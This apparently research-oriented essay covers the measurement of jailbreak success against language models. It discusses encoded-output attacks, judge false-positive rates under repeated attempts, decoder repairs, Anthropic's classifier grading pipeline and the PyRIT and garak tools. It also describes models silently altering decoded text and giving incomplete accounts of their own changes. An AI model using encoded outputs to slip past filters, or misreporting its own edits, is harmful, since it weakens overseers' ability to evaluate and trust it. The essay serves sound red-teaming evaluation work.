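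Of the 50 Vicuna answers that Nguyen and colleagues read, 31 only repeated the request in translation. A scoring model had picked each of the 50 as the best of four candidates, one per language. The fine-tuned classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so it must have counted at least 21 of these 31. If repeating a request doesn't count as harmful help, the classifier's false-positive rate on these 31 answers was at least 68%. A test of the classifier on ordinary answers could easily miss this problem.

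The classifier can also be stricter than the rubric judge. For DeepInception, an attack that asks for layered science-fiction stories, the classifier found no successes, while the rubric judge found a success rate of 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human reference labels for these answers, so they can't say how often each judge was wrong. Their review of the Vicuna answers is strong evidence that the keyword rate is much too high, but it doesn't establish that 2.7% is correct. Nobody has checked how accurately Qwen3-30B applies the rubric.

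### Repeated attempts

When one success in several attempts is enough, the judge has more chances to raise a false alarm. If the model never gives harmful help, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

| False-positive rate per answer | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
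| 5% | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 93% |

A judge that wrongly flags 2% of answers would thus report a success rate of about 40% for a perfectly safe model. This assumes independent errors, and real errors are seldom fully independent. If the judge always made the same mistake on the same 2% of requests, the rate would stay at 2% however many attempts there were. Partial positive correlation would give a rate between 2% and 40%, and a tester would need labelled answers from repeated attempts to find out where.

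Repeated attempts can make up for decoding failures, because an answer lost in one attempt may come through in another. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of producing harmful help, the decoder recovers 60% of those answers, and the judge recognises 90% of the recovered answers. In a single attempt, the test finds 54% of the real successes. Over 25 independent attempts, the model gives harmful help on 93% of requests, and the test correctly finds such an answer on 75% of requests, or about four-fifths of the real successes. Repeated attempts don't help if the same failure occurs every time, as when the model always uses a JSON key that the decoder doesn't recognise.

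So a test with one attempt per request is more likely to understate the success rate, while one with many attempts is more likely to overstate it. Schwinn and colleagues report such overstatement for Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly changed versions of a request. They found that it relied more heavily on the judge's false alarms than other popular attacks did.

They also write that judges performed only slightly better than a coin flip on average. These answers were unusually hard to judge, since another judge had already flagged every one as harmful. Judges would do better on an ordinary mixture with many plain refusals. But the result is relevant to attacks that keep trying until the judge reports a success, because they select answers in much the same way.

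To test the effect of repetition without any attack, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B the same 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. By the keyword rule, every request succeeded at least once, compared with 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. The keyword rate was therefore much too high, but the model probably did give harmful answers to many requests that it normally refused.

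### Huang's best-of-25 results

Huang reports no decoding rate and no error rate for the judge, GPT-4o-mini, so readers can't calculate the bias in the best-of-25 success rates of 83.8% to 91.2%.

The published success rates may be too high, too low or about right. If the judge's errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 7% per answer would be enough to produce a measured rate of 83.8% without a single harmful answer, and about 9% would produce 91.2%. There is no evidence that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, made errors that often. Huang's results with one composition per request also limit how high its false-positive rate could have been. The measured rate can't fall below the false-positive rate as long as the judge flags real successes more often than other answers, and Huang describes the single-composition rates as low. Any harmful answers that the decoders failed to recover would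 have lowered the published rates.

The missing error rates also affect one of Huang's conclusions. When Huang combined all 20 single transformations, the share of requests with at least one success was much higher than for any transformation alone. Huang concluded that different transformations exploit different weaknesses in the models. That may well be true, but false alarms scattered over different requests would produce the same pattern. A tester could distinguish the two only by checking whether the additional successes were real.

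### When two rates are comparable

To compare success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues require that the rates measure comparable quantities and that each rate measures its quantity accurately. Differences in the number of attempts often make the quantities incomparable. They discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation could choose from 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one. With 392 independent attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

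To show how much repetition alone can raise the success rate, researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, using a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over a plain request may have come from having more attempts. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless, such as asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

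Changing the number of answers allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first measured a 64% success rate for an attack that rewrites the request, using up to 25 answers per request, and 32% for DeepInception, using one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The change also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

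A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two models and still distort their measured success rates differently, if its false positive and false negative rates differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful help half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from either one. If the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%, which makes the second model appear much less safe even though the two are equally safe.

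Unequal decoding rates have the same effect. They can also make a model seem safer when attacked than when not attacked. For example, if a model gives harmful help on 20% of requests whether it answers in plain English or in code, a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 gives a measured rate of 22% for plain English but about 15% for a code with a decoding rate of 60%.

The same judge can also rank two models in the wrong order:

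| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 50% |
| Decoding rate | 90% | 40% |
| Measured rate | 28% | 22% |
| Corrected with the average decoding rate, 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Corrected with each model's own decoding rate | 30% | 50% |

Model B gives harmful help more often, but it seems safer because the decoder can't read most of its answers. Adjusting for an average decoding rate doesn't fix this, since it scales both models' results by the same factor and leaves their order wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. Tests with transformed answers also need a separate decoding rate for each model and attack.

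## How can testers decode answers without altering them?

The decoding rate depends on both the model and the decoder. A decoder that accepts only perfectly encoded text discards answers that a person could read, while one that corrects mistakes may give the judge a better answer than the model wrote. Testers can limit both errors by keeping the raw text, recording every correction and trying the decoder on harmless text first.

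### Three decoders and one damaged answer

Suppose a tester asks how to make tea and wants the answer in Morse code, with a space between letters and a slash between words. The slash must have a space on each side. The intended answer is "Steep tea 4 min", or

`... - . . .--. / - . .- / ....- / -- .. -.`

The model makes three slips and writes

`... - . . .--/ - . .- / .... / -- .. -.`

It has left out the last dot of the P, which turns the P into a W, and the dash at the end of the 4, which turns the 4 into an H. It has also left out the space after the P.

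The table compares three decoders. The strict program looks up each signal and stops at the first one that is not in the official Morse code table. The tolerant program ignores case, repairs spacing and replaces any unknown word longer than one letter with the closest word in its dictionary. The third decoder is a language model that is told the text is in Morse.

| Decoder | Possible output | Recovers | Misses | Invents |
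|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict program | An error at `.--/` | Nothing | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Tolerant program | steed tea h min | "tea" and "min" | "steep" and the number | "steed" |
| Language model | Steep tea for 5 minutes. | The instruction and the unit | The number | "5" |

The missing space stops the strict program. If the space were there, the program would return "STEEW TEA H MIN", exactly what the model wrote. The tolerant program can handle the missing space but has no basis for choosing among "steed", "steel", "steep" and "steer", because each differs from "steew" by one letter. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it returns "steed".

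The language model can infer "steep" from the word "tea", but nothing in the text supports its choice of number. Four dots could be what remains of a 4, 5 or 6 after one mark is lost, and all three are plausible steeping times. If the model wrote 4, it would match the intended answer only by luck.

Under the MLCommons standard, evaluators score the meaning a user could extract. A user could work out "steep" but not the number, so the fairest decoding is "Steep tea [unclear] min". To get close to this, a tester can run the strict program first, then repair case and spacing, and use near matches or a language model only on what remains. A tester who records which stage produced each text can report the success rate with and without the repaired answers. A large gap would mean the result depends heavily on the decoder.

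### Anthropic's decoding procedure

Writing a program for every code is impractical when a test includes hundreds of attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used language models instead. They were testing Anthropic's filters for blocking dangerous requests and answers, and some of the attacks asked for answers in codes such as Base64. They graded each answer in four steps:

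1. A language model reads the prompt that produced the answer, but not the answer itself. It writes instructions for undoing any code, with a full table of substitutions if the prompt defines one. It also states whether the answer is likely to need decoding.
2. Another language model receives the instructions and the answer, but not the prompt. It has to decode the whole message without adding, removing or correcting anything, even if the instructions tell it to. It must leave clear English as it is.
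3. A grader compares the decoded text with a list of topics that usually appear when a model without safety training answers the same question.
4. A final model decides whether the text really answers the question. A separate check removes refusals.

Dividing the information this way should make repairs less likely. The model that writes the instructions cannot copy the answer into them, and the model that decodes does not receive the question, so it has less information for filling gaps.

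The decoding prompt also includes an example in which the instructions are to reverse the letters of each word, but the answer is a refusal in ordinary English. The correct output is the refusal, unchanged. A program that reversed the letters anyway would produce gibberish, and a judge might then miss the refusal.

The procedure also has weaknesses. The decoding model has no tools, so it has to decode Base64 itself, although a program could do this exactly. The instructions describe the intended transformation, so the substitution table will be wrong if the tested model shifts letters by four places instead of three. The decoding model may also fail to follow the instruction not to make corrections.

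How much a repair matters depends on the grading threshold. If α is the average number of listed topics that an unrestricted answer covers, an answer in the automated tests had to cover at least

max(2, ⌈α/4⌉)

topics, where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 10, the threshold is 3. An answer that covers ten topics could lose seven in decoding and still pass, so decoding errors would seldom hide a detailed answer. But an answer that covers two topics needs only one more, and a decoder could supply it by turning a garbled word into a relevant one.

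In the appendix that describes the decoding step, Sharma and colleagues report checks only on the grading and give no accuracy figure for the decoding. Separating the topic count from the final decision reduced the number of answers that the system marked as harmful but people found harmless. The researchers also read high-scoring answers from a public contest and found that many lacked the context that would have made them useful.

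The contest paid up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak, and participants had to submit decoded versions of their outputs to make the grading more accurate. This suggests the automatic decoder was not fully reliable. A participant with money at stake might improve an answer while decoding it. As a safeguard, participants also had to send message identifiers, which let the researchers retrieve the exact outputs and regrade the more successful reports.

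For the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues discarded attacks that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This sensibly removes codes that the model could not write. If the check relied on the same decoder, though, it also removed codes that the decoder could not read. Those decoding failures would then not appear in the success rate, and the remaining test set would be smaller and easier to decode.

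A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses "exchange classifiers" to defend against attacks that disguise the output. These classifiers assess each output together with the conversation that led to it. A filter that has the prompt can use it to identify the answer's code, much as the model that writes the decoding instructions does.

### Silent repairs

One user's anecdote shows how a model can alter a text while decoding it. The user gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long Base64 string with a character missing near the start. The first word should have been "CTENIDAE", a family of spiders, but the model wrote "CANDIDATE". Further on, the encoded text contained the phrase "the obit of the Wab". The model silently changed "obit" to "orbit", but it kept "Wab" and added a note that this was probably meant to be "Web".

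A single conversation cannot show how often this happens, but this one is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 often replaced unlikely words with likely ones as it decoded. It also shows that a model's notes on its own changes may be incomplete, so a tester cannot rely on them to find every repair.

In a jailbreak test, a decoder that repairs garbled text can make a failed attack look successful. Suppose the tested model writes instructions but garbles every quantity. Nobody could follow them, so the attack has failed. If the decoder fills in plausible quantities, it supplies the part that makes the answer dangerous, and the judge reads complete instructions and reports a success.

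A language model may also make the opposite error and refuse to decode harmful text, or tone it down. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes a way to detect this. It compares how well a model M decodes harmless and harmful texts under the same encryption e:

Δ = Perf(M, e, harmless texts) − Perf(M, e, harmful texts)

A clearly positive Δ suggests that safety training is interfering with the decoding. The study measured Δ for the models under test, but a tester could also measure it for the decoder. A decoder with a large Δ would do well on every check that uses harmless content but lose the answers the test is meant to find.

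### Tests for a decoder

A tester can use a program and harmless texts to check whether a decoder D repairs errors. The program encodes a text s, changes a few characters of the code and gives the damaged code c to D. The tester can then compare D's output with the original s and with f⁻¹(c), the literal reading of the damaged code.

The Caesar cipher turns "tin" into "wlq". If the program changes the middle letter to s, the resulting "wsq" decodes literally to "tpn".

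| Decoder's output | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The literal reading | tpn | Faithful decoding |
| The original | tin | Correct repair |
| Anything else | pan | Invention or decoding error |

Even correct repairs need attention. If the damaged word is "tin" in an ordinary sentence about baking, a person could also work it out, so the repair does little harm. But the surrounding words may not determine a missing number or unusual name, so testers should damage numbers and names deliberately and count those results separately.

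Several other tests look for particular faults:

- **Nonsense.** Encode random letters. The decoder should return the same random letters, and any fluent English is an invention.
- **Strange but correct text.** Encode "Steep the tea for 40 minutes" without any damage. A decoder that returns 4 minutes has corrected the cook.
- **A missing step.** Remove the third of five steps from a recipe before encoding it. The decoder should return four steps.
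- **Plain English.** Supply an ordinary refusal together with instructions for undoing a cipher. The refusal should come back unchanged.
- **The question.** Decode the same damaged answers with and without the original question in the prompt. If the answers are more complete with the question, the decoder is probably using it to fill gaps.

The nonsense test needs a fair number of strings. If a decoder invents nothing in 20 trials, its true rate of invention could still be as high as about 14%. With 200 trials, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

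### Decoding in open-source frameworks

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for testing AI systems, can convert a model's response before returning it. Microsoft's *Converters* lists "Decoding encoded responses" as one use of this feature. In its worked example, a language model translates an English question into French and later translates the French answer back into English. The printed results show the original and converted versions of each message, so testers can easily check what the converter changed.

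The documentation lists 82 converters, including ones for Base64, Morse code, ROT13 and Atbash. The ROT13 and Atbash converters can serve as decoders because applying either cipher twice restores the original text. The documentation lists no separate decoder for Base64 or Morse code, so a tester would probably have to write one or use a language model.

PyRIT's ready-made encoding test has the model do the decoding instead of the tester. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.scenario.garak.Encoding*, the test sends the model an encoded text, asks for a decoded version and checks whether the model repeats the hidden text. By default, it also sends the same texts unencoded for comparison. The tester knows the correct answer in advance, which avoids the hardest part of the problem.

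The test imitates one in garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. Both frameworks offer exact and approximate matching:

| Method | What counts as a match | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, exact | The whole target text appears in the response | Ignores case and spacing |
| PyRIT, approximate | Enough short pieces of the target appear in the response | Pieces of 3 characters; at least 50% must appear |
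| garak, exact | The response contains the decoded text | The main detector |
| garak, approximate | The response contains part of the decoded text | Pieces of 4 characters; ignores case; an additional detector |

Microsoft's *pyrit analytics* defines PyRIT's approximate score as the share of the target's pieces that also occur in the response. The target "warm bread" has eight three-character pieces, counting the space as a character. The misspelling "wram bread" keeps five of them and scores 0.625, as does "warm broad", which contains a different word. Approximate matching accepts both responses, although exact matching rejects them.

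Changed numbers are harder to catch. "Steep for 9 minutes" contains 14 of the 17 pieces in "steep for 4 minutes", so it scores 0.82, higher than a simple spelling mistake. The method also ignores the order of the pieces, so a recipe with its steps in the wrong order could get a nearly perfect score.

Exact matching can go wrong with short targets. If the program ignores spaces, "a tin" matches "satin". A tester who needs a stricter comparison can use *inspect_ai.scorer*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework. It has an option that requires the whole output to equal the target, though it ignores case by default.

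All these methods need a target text, so they suit decoder tests and harmless questions with one correct answer, but they can't assess an answer the model composed freely.

Testers can also misread a response that only repeats the code. Microsoft's *pyrit.score.DecodingScorer* compares the response with both the original request and its encoded form, so a response that repeats the whole encoded request would count as a match. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 1,500 items, a judge instructed to treat such repetition as a refusal labelled every response that contained only the encoded text as a refusal. The same behaviour can therefore count as a successful attack in one test and a refusal in another. The judge's instructions in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded attacks on models that read images and text, avoid the first error by excluding responses that only quote or repeat the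 request.

Frameworks also need a rule for responses they cannot score. PyRIT normally counts a response as a failed attack if a filter blocked it or it ended in an error. Microsoft's *pyrit score* explains that the written reason attached to the score distinguishes these cases. Testers who keep these reasons can count each type, which the success rate alone does not show.

### A protocol for testers

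Before the test, the tester fixes the exact transformation rule, the decoder, the judge's instructions and how to treat answers that return nothing. Changing the decoder's prompt or underlying model creates a new decoder, which needs new tests. The PyRIT framework handles judges in this way, giving each one an identifier based on its model, instructions and settings, and storing the judge's accuracy under that identifier (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*).

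**Testers can run harmless controls.** Suppose a tester puts 240 harmless questions through the same transformation. The model refuses 10, and another 30 answers are too badly encoded for anyone to read. People who know the code can read the other 200, and the decoder recovers 150 of those.

**Estimate the decoding rate.** The rate is 150/200, or 75%. Dividing by all 240 would mix the decoder's failures with the model's. The usual 95% interval is

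0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.75 ± 0.06

or roughly 69% to 81%. Sharma and colleagues use the same kind of interval for their results. It works poorly near 0% and 100%. If the decoder recovered all 200 answers, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the rate were certain. The Wilson interval, which allows for this, gives about 98% to 100%. Both methods assume independent answers, so 200 answers to 20 questions would carry less information than 200 answers to different questions.

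The interval affects any correction for lost answers. If the judge makes no errors and finds harmful help in 30% of decoded responses, dividing by 0.75 gives a true rate of 40%. Dividing by the ends of the interval gives 37% and 43%.

Testers can have the judge label the raw text and the decoded text separately, without seeing one while labeling the other. Disagreements between the two labels show where to look for faults.

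| Raw text | Decoded text | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The model wrote partly in plain English, or the judge could read the code |
| Success | Failure | The model wrote in plain English and the decoder scrambled it, or the judge raised a false alarm |
| Failure | Success | The model encoded a harmful answer, or the decoder or judge made an error |
| Failure | Failure | The model refused or gave no useful help, or the decoder lost the answer |

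The judge should also label the harmless controls. These contain no attack, so every success it reports is an error. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with plain, harmless prompts, their yes-or-no judge reported successful jailbreaks for 61% to 70% of them, depending on the model, so it was in effect measuring whether the model had answered at all.

**People should check a sample of the answers.** Reviewers should decode the raw text themselves before they read the decoder's version, so that its repairs do not influence them. The sample should include answers that the judge did not flag. Song reports that PyRIT's judges flagged some off-topic replies and missed harmful content behind polite disclaimers. To measure such errors, Microsoft's team and outside experts spent months labelling several hundred responses.

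Suppose the judge flags 40 of 500 answers, a success rate of 8%. Reviewers read all 40 and confirm 30. They also read 100 of the other 460 and find four real successes. At that rate, the 460 unflagged answers would contain about 18 missed successes (0.04 × 460), for a total of 48 and a corrected rate of 9.7%. This estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates from only four successes. Using a Wilson interval for the missed successes, the corrected rate could be between about 7% and 15%. Reading more of the unflagged answers would narrow that range.

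**Report failures by type and transformation.** The figures below are invented and cover 100 harmful requests for each transformation.

| Outcome | Caesar | Base64 | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| Nobody could read the answer | 3 | 22 | 1 |
| A person could read the answer, but the decoder failed | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Decoded, no useful help | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Decoded, harmful help | 30 | 15 | 20 |

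Base64 and JSON both have lower success rates than the Caesar cipher, but for different reasons, which the bottom row alone doesn't show. A better decoder could recover up to 18 more answers in JSON, where the program has trouble separating the answer from its wrapper, but at most six in Base64, where most losses come from the model's own encoding errors.

### From harmless controls to harmful requests

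A decoding rate of 75% on bread recipes may not hold for harmful answers. The interval of 69% to 81% accounts only for chance in the choice of controls, not for this uncertainty.

Harmful answers may be longer or more technical than the controls, and a model-based decoder may refuse them. The tested model may also mix encoded text with plain English by adding a warning before the answer or stopping partway to refuse. A strict decoder that handles every recipe could fail on such a mixture.

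Another difference is that the output filter Sharma and colleagues describe can stop an answer partway through, which should seldom happen to a bread recipe. How much of a stopped answer can still be decoded depends on the transformation. An answer in a Caesar cipher can be decoded up to the point where it stops. A JSON answer without its closing bracket is invalid, so a strict parser returns nothing. If the model was writing the whole text in reverse, only the end of the answer remains.

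These differences can change the conclusion considerably. If the decoder recovered only half of the harmful answers in the example where 30% of decoded responses contained harmful help, the true rate would be 60% instead of 40%.

Testers can check this during the human review by recording whether the decoder recovered each harmful answer that reviewers can read in the raw text. The sample needs to include answers for which the decoder returned nothing, or the estimated recovery rate will be too high. If reviewers find 20 such harmful answers in a random sample and the decoder recovered 10, the estimate is 50%, with an interval from about 30% to 70%. That is imprecise, but it suggests that the 75% from the controls is too high for harmful answers.
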